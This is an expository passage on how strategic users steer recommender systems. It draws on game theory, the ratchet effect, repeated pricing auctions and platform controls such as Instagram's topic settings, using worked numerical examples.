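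#### Feeds that don't respond to weak signals

Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, give a reason why occasional feedback may achieve nothing. They studied a randomised experiment on a large short-video platform. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the platform boosted videos of celebrities telling people to go to bed. Late-night use rose by 14.75% among users in the campaign, and their overall use rose by 2.18%. Use remained higher for weeks after the boost ended.

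Luo and colleagues argue that the platform had been showing some users too little celebrity content to learn that they liked it. In their model, updating recommendations is costly, so the system leaves them unchanged when the evidence is too weak to justify an update. They call this range of weak evidence the inaction zone. The campaign produced enough new responses to move the system out of this zone, and the feeds then changed for weeks.

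A user who wants calm music could face the same obstacle. She can refuse the singer, but if the service hardly ever plays calm music, she has few chances to show she likes it. A few refusals spread over a month might have no effect, while the same number in one evening might change her feed. The experiment didn't test this, because its users were responding to content the platform had promoted, not trying to get rid of something.

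For YouTube, the 2023 audit described earlier gives only rough limits on how many refusals it takes to clear a type of video from the homepage. Far-right videos were gone after 40 or fewer refusals, but 40 were not enough to clear left-wing videos.

### Asking for a topic directly

Some platforms now let users state what they want, which can remove the need for refusals. Instagram's "Your Algorithm" lets people opt in or out of topics (Hutchinson, 2026, *Meta publishes explainer on Your Algorithm controls*). Instagram extended these controls to the main feed in June 2026 (Bell, 2026, *You can personalize your Instagram algorithm now*), and later that month MediaPost's *Instagram Tests 'Real Time' Algorithm Customization* (2026) reported a test of further controls.

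*CLEAR* (Guo, Mirghaderi and colleagues at Meta, 2026) describes the system the company built behind these controls. Among people who added new interests and went on to watch more than ten videos, the average user received a matching video later the same day for 79.6% of those interests. Most of their requests therefore got a response within a day of ordinary use.

Some of those videos would have appeared anyway. In a randomised experiment, Guo and colleagues switched off the parts of the system that act on new requests, and the share of requests matched the same day fell by 33.5 percentage points. A substantial share was still matched because the ordinary algorithm sometimes recommends the right topic by chance.

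When a user can type a request to change her feed, how far ahead she must look depends on the effort of typing it and on how much of the feed it changes. Suppose the effort lowers her utility by 0.5, and each video the request replaces raises it by 0.2. If the request changes the whole feed, she comes out ahead at the third video. If it changes one video in twenty, she breaks even after 50 videos. The second case may be closer to Instagram, where content matching declared interests made up at least 5% of recommendations for 82.6% of eligible users who had declared an interest.

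A request also lasts, because Instagram stores it separately from the interests it infers from behaviour, and later inferences don't overwrite it. The benefit in future sessions makes the effort easier to justify, even for a user who is about to close the app.

Getting rid of a topic is less certain. Guo and colleagues supplemented Instagram's existing filter with a method that demotes videos similar to a topic the user had asked not to see. Compared with the filter alone, this reduced the share of such topics that reappeared by 11.8% on the same day and by 24% after 28 days. Some unwanted topics therefore still got through, and a user may have to keep refusing them. TikTok's "Manage Topics" menu covers only 12 topics. Mental health isn't one of them, though it took more skips to undo than cats or politics in the Washington Post analysis.

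Meta's data also contain signs of the conflict between deliberate and impulsive choices in Shirali's model. When 393 users reviewed the interests that Instagram had inferred for them, they rejected about 11.5%, and in 41% of those cases they said they had viewed the content without being interested in it. Users liked 11.55% of the recommendations that matched their declared interests, compared with 9.9% of other recommendations, but they spent 10% less time on each. As with calm music in the example, people seem to enjoy requested videos more but watch them for less time. A platform that judged recommendations by watch time alone would have a reason to stop honouring the requests.

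## What changes when the platform is not bound to a fixed algorithm?

A user who tells Instagram what she wants to see has to trust it to keep using that request in her favour. The steering calculations avoided this problem by assuming that the platform follows a rule she can rely on. If the platform can instead decide afresh at every interaction what to do with her answers, each side has to consider what the other will do later, and a known last interaction can ruin their cooperation from the start. (The figures for the trust game, the ad-free hours and the film example below are new calculations.)

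### A small trust game

Suppose a music service asks the user before each song what she is in the mood for. She can answer candidly, or guardedly by saying "anything". The service can use a candid answer to help her, by playing songs that suit her mood, or exploit it by playing songs that record labels pay it to push on listeners in that mood.

| User's answer | What the service does with it | User's payoff | Service's payoff |
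|---|---|---|---|
| Guarded | Nothing | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Candid | Uses it for her | 1 | 1 |
| Candid | Uses it against her | 0.4 | 2 |

If the user and the service interact only once, the service will use a candid answer against her, because it gets 2 by doing so and only 1 by treating her fairly. She expects this, so she gives a guarded answer and gets 0.8 instead of 0.4. Both would have done better with a candid answer and fair treatment.

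Repeating the interaction over ten songs doesn't help if both sides know that the tenth is the last. At the tenth song, the service has no future dealings with her to protect, so she will be guarded however it has treated her. Fair treatment at the ninth song therefore can't earn the service a candid answer at the tenth, so she is guarded at the ninth as well. The same reasoning applies back to the first song. She ends up with 8 and the service with 5, when each could have had 10. A fixed algorithm prevents this because it can't change its behaviour as the end approaches.

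*Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues, 1982) sets out the same argument for the prisoners' dilemma, where both players face a temptation. Each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. If the last round is known, both defect in every round, however many there are.

### How likely must another interaction be?

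Now suppose that nobody knows which song will be the last, and that another follows with probability γ. The user answers candidly until the service first betrays her and is guarded from then on. A service that always treats her fairly can expect 1/(1 − γ). If it betrays her now, it gets 2 at once and 0.5 for every later song. Fair treatment pays when

1/(1 − γ) ≥ 2 + 0.5γ/(1 − γ),

which is the same as γ ≥ 2/3, or an effective horizon of at least three songs. Below that threshold she can't get the service to treat her fairly every time, because permanent guardedness is already the harshest response she has.

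The threshold applies to the service's γ, not the user's. She can judge each song separately, since a candid answer is worth 1 to her now if she expects fair treatment. She only has to remember whether the service has betrayed her. The service's γ is the probability that she stays multiplied by the service's own discount factor. If both are 0.8, γ is 0.64, which is below the threshold, so the service will betray her.

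She also has to notice the betrayal. If the service can exploit her for m songs before she becomes guarded, the condition becomes γᵐ ≥ 2/3. The service then needs an effective horizon of about eight songs if she notices after three, and about 25 if she notices after ten. She doesn't always have to stay guarded forever. If γ = 0.9 and she notices immediately, giving three guarded answers before answering candidly again is enough to make betrayal unprofitable.

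Cooperation can fail even when there is no last interaction. *The Folk Theorems for Repeated Games* (Benoît and Krishna, 1998) gives an example in which two players each get 2 by cooperating and nothing if both defect. A player who defects against a cooperator gets 5, and the cooperator loses 3. There is always a chance of another round, but it falls gradually towards one half. If the chance were a constant γ, cooperation would require 2/(1 − γ) to be at least 5, so γ would have to be at least 0.6. Once the chance falls below 0.6, cooperation can't last, and so it fails in the earlier rounds too. If a defector gets 4 instead of 5, the threshold is 0.5. The chance never falls that low, and the players can cooperate if it declines slowly enough. A user who is drifting away from a service could therefore affect it in the same way as one who has announced her last day.

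### Why a known ending need not destroy trust

#### More than one way to end

In the trust game, the user's only credible plan for the last song is to be guarded, so she can't use that song to reward or punish the service. She can do this in games where the last interaction has more than one equilibrium.

Suppose each interaction also begins with an optional live session, which the service has to prepare and the user has to join. If both take part, the session is worth 0.1 to the user and 0.6 to the service. If only one takes part, that side loses a little. Each side does best by doing what the other does, so it is an equilibrium for both to take part and also for both to stay away.

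With ten interactions, as long as the service treats her fairly, the user can now be candid for the first eight, guarded for the last two, and join every session. If it betrays her, she gives only guarded answers and both sides abandon the sessions. By betraying her at the eighth interaction, the service would gain 1 but lose two sessions worth 1.2 in total, so it treats her fairly. At the ninth, it would lose only one session, which is too little to deter it. With 100 interactions, she can be candid for the first 98.

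Benoit and Krishna (1985), in *Finitely Repeated Games*, prove a much more general result. Under weak conditions, a long enough game with a known ending has equilibria that come arbitrarily close to any average payoffs the game makes possible, provided each player gets at least what the others cannot prevent them from getting. In the 1998 version, the main condition is that each player has two equilibria of the single round that give them different payoffs. Benoit and Krishna explain that the threat at the end can be tiny compared with the whole game. It only has to stop the last few rounds from unravelling, because the earlier rounds leave enough time for other punishments.

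They also consider players who pass up small gains. Betraying the user at the tenth song gains the service only 1, or 0.1 per song averaged over the session. A service that ignores gains this small could treat the user fairly to the end. A standard objection to averaging the gain is that 1 is large relative to what the service can still earn at that point.

#### A little doubt about the other side

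Trust can also survive if the user suspects that an internal rule may bind the service to use her answers for her benefit. A candid answer is worth giving only if the chance of fair treatment is at least two thirds. At two thirds, her expected payoff is (2/3 × 1) + (1/3 × 0.4) = 0.8, the same as if she were not candid. At the last song, only a rule-bound service would treat her fairly, so she must believe there is at least a two-thirds chance that the rule exists.

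With two songs left, a service without the rule may treat her fairly to appear bound by it. This makes candour safer, so she needs to be only (2/3)², or 44%, sure of the rule to be candid. With n songs left, the figure is (2/3)ⁿ. If she starts 10% sure and there are 20 songs, a service without the rule still treats her fairly for the first 14, then starts to betray her at random. If she starts only 1% sure, it treats her fairly for the first eight.

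Kreps and colleagues introduced this kind of doubt into the repeated prisoners' dilemma. One player thinks there is a small chance that the other can only play tit-for-tat, which means cooperating first and then copying the opponent's previous move. If the other player can in fact choose freely, any departure from tit-for-tat reveals that freedom, and both players then defect to the end. That player does better by imitating tit-for-tat while enough rounds remain.

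The upper limit on the number of rounds with any defection therefore depends on the strength of the doubt but not on the length of the game. Suppose mutual cooperation is worth 1, defecting against a cooperator 1.5 and cooperating against a defector −1. If one player is 10% sure that the other plays tit-for-tat, defection can occur only in the last 73 rounds, setting aside equilibria that both players could improve on. At 1%, the figure is 703. These limits are loose, since the formula still gives ten rounds under complete certainty, when Kreps and colleagues would expect defection only in the last one. In *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Andreoni and Miller found that the model seemed to predict laboratory play well.

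The doubt doesn't have to be real. Suppose one player knows the other is an opportunist, but the opportunist isn't sure that the first player knows. The opportunist keeps up the pretence and the first player acts deceived, because both gain from it.

Some kinds of doubt about the players don't help sustain cooperation. If one player might simply enjoy mutual cooperation, and everyone knows that the other doesn't, both still defect in every round of the repeated prisoners' dilemma. In the trust game, doubt about the service alone is enough to sustain cooperation, because only the service has an incentive to defect.

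*Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* shows that uncertainty about the ending can also make cooperation possible, even if the number of rounds is only slightly short of common knowledge. The number is common knowledge when both players know it, know that the other knows it, and so on without end. The date of a user's last visit is rarely common knowledge between her and the service, so the complete unravelling in the ten-song example is an extreme case.

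However, most of these results show only that trust can arise, not that it will. In the endless game and the game with live sessions, giving guarded answers throughout is also an equilibrium. The prediction is firmer when the user suspects that the service may be playing tit-for-tat, because every equilibrium then includes cooperation if the game is long enough. But Benoît and Krishna show that another form of doubt, confined to the end of the game, can support almost any average outcome. The prediction therefore depends on exactly what the user suspects about the service.

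### The ratchet effect

In the trust game, the service can exploit an answer only once, when the user gives it. Other information remains useful to the service. For example, if a user shows that she would pay a high price, the service can charge her that price from then on. Economists call this problem the ratchet effect.

The standard example comes from central planning. Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole (1985), in *Planning under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect*, study a planner who sets a firm's incentive scheme, observes its output and then revises the scheme. The planner can't commit in advance to how it will revise the scheme. A productive firm that reveals its productivity faces more demanding terms later, so it holds back. In the 1983 version of their two-period model, Freixas and colleagues show that the planner may pay a larger bonus per unit in the first period than would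 be best in a one-period model, so that the firm loses more money by holding back. Tirole and Laffont (1988) analyse a related two-period problem with an agent who can quit before the second period.

#### More time left means less candour

*Contract Renegotiation and Coasian Dynamics* (Hart and Tirole, 1988) applies the problem to a seller and a buyer who trade repeatedly. Liang's lecture notes on the paper, which have the same title, set out a version in which the buyer rents something in each of a fixed number of periods.

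Suppose the music service rents out an ad-free hour in each session and sets a new price each time. The hour is worth 1 to keen users and 0.4 to casual ones. If only keen users buy at the current price, a purchase identifies the buyer as keen. She will then pay 1 in every later session, which leaves her with no gain. If she refuses, the service takes her for a casual user and charges 0.4, and she gains 0.6 each time. She therefore buys at price p only if

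1 − p ≥ 0.6 · (γ + γ² + … + γⁿ⁻¹),

where n is the number of sessions left. The next table shows the highest price at which she would identify herself.

| Sessions left (n) | γ = 1 | γ = 0.6 | γ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| 3 | −0.20 | 0.42 | 0.66 |
| 4 | −0.80 | 0.29 | 0.63 |

At a price of 0.4 or less, casual users buy too, so the service learns nothing from a purchase. A patient user will therefore identify herself only in the last session. With γ = 0.6, the service can tell keen users from casual ones only if three or fewer sessions remain. A user with γ below 0.5 cares so little about later sessions that the service can identify her no matter how many remain.

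When more sessions remain, the user has more reason to hide what she wants, because she would pay the higher price for longer if she revealed it. The horizon has the opposite effect on steering.

The service also loses from this. Suppose half of its users are keen, nobody discounts the future and there are ten sessions. The service charges 0.4 for each of the first nine sessions and 1 for the last, which earns it 4.1 per user on average. If it could commit to charging 1 throughout, it would earn 5. According to Liang, a seller who rents to anonymous buyers earns as much without commitment as with it. Anonymous buyers have no reason to hide their tastes, because the seller won't recognise them next time.

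The problem persists even when the interaction has no known end. In *Dynamic Contracting with Limited Commitment and the Ratchet Effect*, Gerardi and Maestri study a firm and a worker who may interact forever, when only the worker knows how productive they are. If both are extremely patient and the worker is unlikely to be productive, the firm offers both types the same contract and never learns which type it has. If the worker is likely to be productive, the firm dismisses an unproductive one at the start.

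#### When does it apply to recommendations?

The ratchet effect arises when the platform can use what it learns at the user's expense. Personalised prices are the clearest case, because the user loses what the platform gains from a higher price. In the advertising auctions that Amin and colleagues studied, the buyer also rejected prices she was willing to pay, but the seller had announced its pricing rule in advance. Without an announced rule, the buyer also has to guess how the seller will exploit what it learns.

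Advertising can give a user reason to reveal some preferences and hide others. She may be happy for a service to know that she wants a new guitar, since the ads she sees will be more useful. She has more reason to hide that she would stay even if it played twice as many ads. Time spent on the platform can cause the same conflict. If the service profits from long sessions, a user at work can safely reveal that she likes calm music, but not which singer she finds hard to turn off.

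The problem disappears when the platform's interests match the user's. If using a candid answer against the user earned the service 0.9 instead of 2, it would do better to treat her fairly at every song, including the last, so she could be candid whether one song remained or a thousand. In the cold-start model of Haupt and colleagues, the platform had the same payoff as its users, so users behaved strategically only to make sure it understood them.

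### Long-lived platforms and one-time users

A platform may last for decades while many of its users come only once. In the trust game, these users can still be candid, because a user's decision didn't depend on her own future. If each new user can see how the service treated earlier ones, the threshold is still γ ≥ 2/3, where γ now includes the chance that another user arrives. Otherwise, the service has no reputation to protect and every user is guarded.

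One-time users cause a different problem when the platform needs them to try something new. An early viewer bears the risk of watching an unknown film, but later viewers benefit from what the platform learns. *Optimal Design for Social Learning* (Che and Hörner, 2015) models a platform that aims to maximise the welfare of all its users. The platform gets early users to explore by recommending unknown films a little more than the evidence justifies.

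Suppose 45 of every 100 new films are good. A viewer gains 0.5 from watching a good film and loses 0.5 from watching a bad one, so without more information nobody watches. Before release, the platform learns that five of the films are good and knows nothing more about the other 95. If it recommends only those five, early viewers gain, but the platform learns nothing about the rest.

The platform can instead recommend each of the other films to a third of the early viewers, who can't tell these recommendations from the well-founded ones. Each viewer then gets about 37 recommendations on average, half of them for good films, so viewers gain nothing on average by following them. If the platform recommended these films to more viewers, they would ignore its recommendations. In the second period, it recommends only films it knows to be good, and by then it knows of more. The average gain per film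 rises from 0.025 to 0.092 for later viewers and falls from 0.025 to zero for early ones. If the platform gives later viewers 0.9 times as much weight as early ones, the total gain is larger.

This requires commitment, even though the platform is benevolent. Once viewers trust its recommendations, it could raise total welfare further by sending unfounded ones to more than a third of them, but viewers who expected this would stop watching. In the longer model, the platform therefore sends very few unfounded recommendations just after release, when viewers know it can't have learned much. It gradually sends them more often, and stops once the film seems too unlikely to be good.

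If early viewers can wait, they may leave the exploring to others. Che and Hörner find that the platform should then release no information for a while before issuing a burst of recommendations. They also point out that a platform with many products can compensate its users, because someone who explores one film benefits from what others have learned about older ones. A regular user is therefore better compensated for exploring than a viewer who comes for a single new release.

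One-time users may also stop teaching a platform because its advice is already good. *Deviation-Based Learning* (Komiyama and Noda, 2021) considers a navigation app that has traffic data but no information about dangerous roads, and local drivers who know the roads but not the traffic. The app learns when drivers ignore its advice. Once the advice is fairly good, each driver does best to follow it, so the app stops learning before all its mistakes are corrected. A driver who will never return has no reason to deviate just to correct it. If the app shows when it rates two routes about equally, drivers choose for themselves and the app can learn from their choices again. In one simulation, this reduced the total loss to drivers by 99%, and the advantage grows with the number of drivers.

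Short-lived users can also make a platform's task easier. In *No-regret Bayesian Recommendation to Homogeneous Users* (Feng, Tang and Xu, 2022), a platform commits to a policy for learning which videos users will accept, and each user considers only the current video. If the platform knows how users rank the videos, its total loss over T users from not initially knowing their tastes can grow as slowly as log log T. Going from a thousand users to a million raises log log T by only about a third. This result relies on users having no reason to mislead the platform. A returning user who looked ahead might skip videos she would otherwise accept, to make the platform more selective.

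### Competition for a user's software agent

A user can also discipline a platform by going elsewhere. In *Toward User-Centered Agentic Recommendation*, Zheng, Hong and colleagues (2026) model a software agent that asks several platforms for recommendations and chooses one for the user. Platforms can exaggerate how well their items suit the user. The agent sees an item's true value only if the user consumes it, and then updates its record of how much that platform exaggerates. The agent never changes this rule, while the platforms in the main simulations learn by trial and error. Neither side works backwards from a last round, so a longer horizon helps mainly by giving the agent more time to check the platforms' claims.

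Without such records, it is an equilibrium for every platform to claim a perfect match, and the agent's choice is then no better than random. With them, enough interactions guarantee that the user benefits compared with staying on her original platform. If the expected advantage stays the same, the number that suffices grows in proportion to the number of platforms, because each platform needs a separate record and each interaction checks only one. Adding users doesn't speed this up, because their agents don't share records.

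Suppose a user's current service is worth 0.8 to her, one competitor is worth 1 and another 30 are worth nothing, but all 32 claim to be perfect. Zheng and colleagues prove that she can average at most 0.11 over the first 16 interactions, even if the agent fully corrects each record after a single try. She would have done far better by keeping her current service, even though a better one was available from the start.

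In a simulated market with 16 platforms, users after 64 rounds were on average worse off than with their original platform. After 4,096 rounds, they were on average better off by 0.048 on a scale from 0 to 1, though about a third were still worse off. The guarantee can be very conservative. In a separate test with 16 platforms whose exaggeration could vary only within limits, it required 1,465 rounds, but users were already ahead on average by round 128. A longer horizon doesn't help much if the alternatives are hardly better. In markets built from Amazon product data, the average user was still slightly behind after 4,096 rounds, although the difference could be due to chance.

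## How can a platform make straightforward responses the user's best choice?

A user steers because she expects the platform to react while she is still there to benefit. If it reacted late enough, she would do best to respond as a naive user does. Much of the theory on long-lived participants relies on such delays, but they only work on people who care when the reaction comes. (The worked figures for songs, films and prices below are new calculations.)

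### Delaying the platform's reaction

Suppose the music service waits for d further songs before it acts on what it has observed. Meanwhile it keeps playing the singer, and the user can listen to those songs without undoing her refusals. Steering then gives her nothing for k songs, rₐ for the next d and r_b for the remaining n − k − d. This is better than listening to the singer throughout when

n > k · r_b / (r_b − rₐ) + d.

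Each song of delay raises the threshold by one song. With k = 1 and ten songs left, a delay of five removes the user's incentive to decline, because declining and listening both give her 8. The table shows what three users gain by declining the current song.

| Delay (d) | Ten songs left, known ending | γ = 0.9, no last interaction | Limiting payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.2 per song |
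| 2 | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.2 per song |
| 5 | 0 | 0.26 | 0.2 per song |
| 8 | −0.60 | −0.03 | 0.2 per song |

The first two users both have a horizon of ten songs, but the discounting user stops steering only when the delay reaches eight songs. With a known ending, each song of delay takes one calm song away from a user who steers. With discounting, it takes away a tenth of the remaining gain, so each further song of delay matters less. The difference is much larger for longer horizons. A delay of 95 songs is enough to stop a user with 100 songs left from steering, but stopping a discounting user with an effective horizon of 100 songs takes a delay of 320. No delay affects the third user, who cares only about the feed she ends up with.

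The user also has to know about the delay. Suppose she has ten songs left and the service secretly waits for five refusals before switching to calm music. She declines the first song, hears the singer again and assumes that one more refusal will be enough. Calm music doesn't arrive until the seventh song, after she has declined five, and she ends up with 4.8 instead of 8. The delay has left her worse off and given the service four more strategic responses than it would have collected otherwise.

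### A general bound

Haghtalab, Lykouris and colleagues (2022), in *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents*, give a bound that applies whenever one side commits to a rule and the other responds to it repeatedly. In their notation, a response first affects the platform's choice D rounds later, so D = d + 1. If every payoff lies between 0 and 1, everything the user can receive from that round onwards is worth at most

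γᴰ + γᴰ⁺¹ + γᴰ⁺² + … = γᴰ / (1 − γ).

She will therefore never give up more than this amount today. The next table shows how large D must be to keep that amount at or below 0.01.

| Discount factor | Effective horizon | D needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 8 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 66 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 917 |

The bound covers the most extreme case, in which one response turns an endless series of worthless items into an endless series of perfect ones. At γ = 0.9, it guarantees that nobody will give up 0.8 once D reaches 24. In the singer example, D = 9 is enough to stop the listener from doing so, because a better feed gains her only 0.2 per song.

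A small incentive to answer strategically always remains. A user who is almost indifferent between two responses may still pick the slightly worse one, so the platform has to learn from answers that are only approximately straightforward. Haghtalab and colleagues illustrate this with a seller searching for the highest price a buyer will pay. In an ordinary binary search, the seller tries 0.5 and, if the buyer accepts, concludes that the good is worth at least 0.5 to the buyer. In their version, the seller concludes at this step only that it is worth at least 0.25. Each step removes a quarter of the range instead of half, but a small lie can't make the seller rule out the buyer's true value.

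#### Batches

Many systems update on a schedule, for example once a night. Unlike a fixed delay, this makes the wait depend on when the user responds. If the service updates after every ten songs, a user who declines the first song waits through nine more, while a user who declines the tenth hears the result immediately, so a strategic user would save her refusal for the tenth song.

Haghtalab and colleagues solve this by alternating between two copies of the learning algorithm. The first copy chooses songs 1 to 10, the second chooses songs 11 to 20, and the first then chooses again, using the responses to songs 1 to 10. As a result, between 10 and 19 songs pass before a response affects which song is chosen. They prove that this at most doubles the platform's loss from having to learn.

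#### What slower learning costs

The crudest way to create a delay of D rounds is to run D copies of the algorithm in rotation. Each copy receives only one of every D responses, so the platform repeats the same mistakes, and its total loss can be up to D times as large as with a single copy.

The platform can often do better by using the waiting time well. In the pricing example, the seller tests one price, then charges a lower price it knows the buyer will accept until it can safely act on the buyer's response to the test. As the seller learns more, this safe price gets closer to the buyer's true value, so the seller loses less revenue by waiting. When the buyer's value varies from round to round, the seller instead rotates through several prices and drops the bad ones. If it must wait 60 rounds to act on the evidence and four prices are in rotation, it offers any given bad price only about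 15 more times. In both cases, apart from logarithmic factors, the delay adds a fixed amount to the loss instead of multiplying it.

The platform also has to know how patient its users are. For platforms that don't know this, Haghtalab and colleagues suggest running several versions with delays of 2, 4, 8 and so on. The platform uses the quick answers from the versions with short delays as long as they are consistent with the reliable answers from the versions with long delays.

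### What a seller can learn from a patient buyer

Repeated pricing gives the most exact results on how a buyer's patience limits what a seller can learn. In the advertising auctions described earlier, Amin and colleagues measure the seller's loss relative to what it would have earned by charging a truthful buyer the best fixed price. If the buyer always values the good the same, the best price is that value.

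They prove that for any rule the seller announces, some buyer will make it lose at least a twelfth of her horizon, which is the sum of her discount weights over the T rounds. With values between 0 and 1, a discount factor γ of 0.9 and 1,000 rounds, the horizon is 10 and the minimum loss is about 0.8, which the seller would hardly notice. If the buyer doesn't discount, her horizon is all 1,000 rounds and the minimum loss is about 83. The loss then grows in proportion to the number of rounds, so the seller never gets close to what it would earn if it knew her value.

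#### Why patience protects the buyer

The proof reduces the repeated game to a single sale. The seller asks the buyer for her value and works out the price and outcome that a buyer with that value would have got in each round under the announced rule. It then picks a round at random, giving earlier rounds more weight to match the buyer's discounting, and gives her that round's price and outcome. She has no reason to lie, because lying would only get her the results of the strategy used by a buyer with a different value, and she could have used that strategy in the repeated game if it had suited her better.

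In a single sale, a seller who doesn't know the buyer's value will do badly against some buyer. For example, a price of 0.5 forgoes 0.5 from a buyer who would pay 1 and earns nothing from one who would pay only 0.49. Amin and colleagues show that every truthful scheme for a single sale loses at least a twelfth against some buyer. The repeated rule loses at least this much for each unit of the buyer's horizon.

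The seller can still find out what a patient buyer would pay. If it sets prices at random and ignores her answers, she has no reason to lie, and it soon has a good estimate of her value. But it can't profit from the estimate, because if it had announced a rule that used her answers, she would have answered differently.

*Optimal Pricing in Repeated Posted-Price Auctions* (Vanunts and Drutsa, 2018) reaches a similar conclusion for a seller who already knows how values vary across buyers. If the seller and buyer discount the future equally, or neither discounts it, the seller can't do better than charge one constant price throughout. So in the ad-free hour example, no announced rule can earn more than the constant price of 1. Charging for everything in advance earns just as much. Learning from the buyer's responses can raise revenue when the buyer is less patient than the seller.

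#### Making lies expensive

If the buyer does discount, the seller can try to make her lose more by lying than she gains. With an ordinary binary search, she loses very little by lying. Someone who would pay 0.8 can reject the opening price of 0.5, and the seller will never charge her more than 0.5 again.

Mohri and Muñoz Medina (2014), in *Revenue Optimization in Posted-Price Auctions with Strategic Buyers*, propose that the seller repeat a rejected price for r rounds before lowering it. A buyer who lies then has to refuse an acceptable price r times, much as the listener has to refuse the singer k times. With γ = 0.9, an opening price of 0.5 and r = 50, their formula implies that only a buyer with a value between 0.50 and about 0.54 could gain by lying. However, the seller also sells nothing during those 50 rounds to honest buyers who can't afford the opening price.

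A music service could also raise k, the number of refusals it requires, instead of adding a delay. With a known ending and values of 0.8 and 1, one extra refusal raises the threshold by five songs, as would a delay of five songs. But the delay is much worse for a listener who finds the singer boring and values the singer's songs at only 0.1. With ten songs left, she gets a total value of 8 if the service requires two refusals, and 4.5 if it requires one refusal and then waits for five songs. She gives up little by refusing one more song, whereas the delay makes her sit through five more songs she hardly enjoys.

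#### When the seller doesn't know how long the buyer will stay

Under both Mohri and Muñoz Medina's rule and Amin and colleagues' falling-price rule, the seller uses the number of rounds, T, to decide how finely to adjust the price. But a seller in an advertising exchange usually doesn't know T, as Drutsa (2017) points out in *On consistency of optimal pricing algorithms in repeated posted-price auctions*. The next table compares how the total loss grows with T for a buyer with a fixed value and a fixed discount factor.

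| Pricing rule | Must the seller know T? | Growth of the total loss |
|---|---|---|
| Lower the price by a fixed proportion after each rejection (Amin and colleagues) | Yes | √T |
| Repeat each rejected price several times (Mohri and Muñoz Medina) | Yes | log T · log log T |
| Never lower the price (Drutsa) | No | log log T |

The rule of never charging more than a price the buyer has rejected fails when T is unknown. Suppose the good is worth slightly more to her than the current price. If she accepts, she gains almost nothing now or later, because the price will never fall again. Rejecting gets her lower prices later, so she rejects, even if the seller repeats the price a few times before lowering it. From then on, the seller always charges at least a little less than it could, and over an unlimited number of rounds that loss adds up without limit. If the seller knew T, it could make its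 price steps small enough to keep the loss negligible.

Drutsa's new rule avoids this by never lowering its price. An earlier rule of Drutsa's lowers the price after a rejection but can raise it again later. The loss under both rules grows as log log T, the slowest rate possible even against a buyer who never lies.

For buyers whose value varies, Amin and colleagues divide time into phases, each twice as long as the last, so this seller doesn't need to know T either. The seller tries out prices in the first part of each phase, then charges the one that earned the most for the rest of it. The buyer has no reason to lie in the second part, because nothing she does there affects later prices. Lying in the first part can still benefit her, but if that part is long, an impatient buyer gives up too much while waiting for the lower price to make lying worthwhile.

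### What carries over to recommendation

The bound on what a user will give up applies unchanged to recommendation because it depends only on her own payoffs. But the minimum loss, like the ratchet effect, arises because the seller uses what it learns against the buyer, so it matters for personalised prices but not for a service whose interests match the user's.

A straightforward response also reveals less in recommendation than in pricing. A truthful buyer who accepts a price of 0.5 shows that she values the good at 0.5 or more. A listener who plays the singer shows only that she prefers the singer to nothing, but the service needs to know whether she would prefer calm music. If the service delays its reaction long enough to stop her steering, it removes a distortion from its data, but it also loses the only sign she was giving of what she wanted, because she now responds the same way as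 a devoted fan.

Asking users directly can fill this gap, if they have no reason to lie. Wu, Zhong and Yang (2025), in *Learning to Lead*, study a model in which the agent's private circumstances change from round to round, as a listener's mood might. The agent reports these circumstances each round, truthfully or not, and then takes an action the platform can't see. The platform observes only the reports, its own choices and their outcomes, and its own payoff. Their algorithm first uses delay to make the agent behave almost as if only the current round mattered. It then estimates the agent's preferences in each situation from the reports, and allows for the uncertainty in these estimates when deciding which plans would give the agent a reason to misreport.

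Wu and colleagues show that the platform's total loss grows roughly in proportion to the square root of the number of rounds, T, so with a hundred times as many rounds, the average loss per round is about a tenth as large. The platform doesn't need to know T or the agent's discount factor. But the agent knows both, as well as the platform's algorithm and everyone's payoffs, which is far more than most listeners know about a music service.

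### Do users care when the platform reacts?

All these delays rely on discounting, and Cen and colleagues argue in the 2023 paper that such delays are unlikely to solve the problem in practice. Their strategic user thinks about how the platform will use her data, but gives little thought to when. If she skips a cat video because "it will ruin my feed", she may not have any date in mind, in which case a delay of 66 videos wouldn't change her decision.

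Whether a delay discourages strategic behavior depends on the person and the decision. Someone who wants better music for the next hour has good reason to give up trying to influence a service that won't react until tomorrow. Someone who expects to keep her account for years may not care about a day's delay, even if she values later recommendations less, because she will hear thousands more songs. A delay long enough to discourage her would also leave the service weeks behind any real change in her tastes.

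Cen and colleagues are also sceptical of platforms that look for signals users don't know about. In their example, Facebook notices that people choose their "likes" strategically, so it measures how long they look at each post instead. Once users learn this, they start to control their scrolling as well, and they trust the platform less. Correcting the data afterwards is no easier, because people behave strategically in many ways and for many reasons.

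#### When steering helps the platform

As the film example showed, a platform doesn't always lose when its users behave strategically. Cen and colleagues prove that, with a fixed algorithm, strategic behaviour never lowers the platform's payoff if that payoff is the same as the user's. They extend the result to a platform that earns 1 for every click, while the user gains 1 by clicking on something she likes and loses 1 by clicking on something she doesn't.

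In this case, the platform always earns at least as much as the user gains. A naive user clicks only on what she likes, so the two payoffs are equal. If she can gain more by steering the recommendations, the platform must earn at least as much as her new payoff, which is more than it earned before.

The result no longer holds if the platform earns more from some items than from others. If a listener plays the singer for twice as long as calm music while working, and the service earns money for every minute, it earns half as much from each interaction once the listener has steered it towards calm music.

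#### How steering corrupts the data

Even a platform that gains from steering today may draw the wrong conclusions from it. The toxicity filter described earlier raised clicks when the platform expected them to fall. That platform divided users into only three types, but Cen and colleagues prove that a richer model doesn't solve the problem. Even if a platform's list of user models contains a close match for every possible way of responding, an arbitrarily small change to the algorithm can make its forecast for some users almost as wrong as possible.

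A strategic user's behaviour can change abruptly. In the film example, she ignores comedies as long as fewer than one recommendation in six is random. Suppose the platform raises the random share from 16% to 17%. Because she has never clicked on a comedy, the platform expects no comedy clicks after the change either. But ignoring comedies no longer benefits her, so she starts clicking on every film she likes and receives an even mixture of the two kinds. A quarter of her recommendations are now comedies that she clicks on. The platform's description of her old behaviour was accurate, and adding more detail would not have helped it predict this change.

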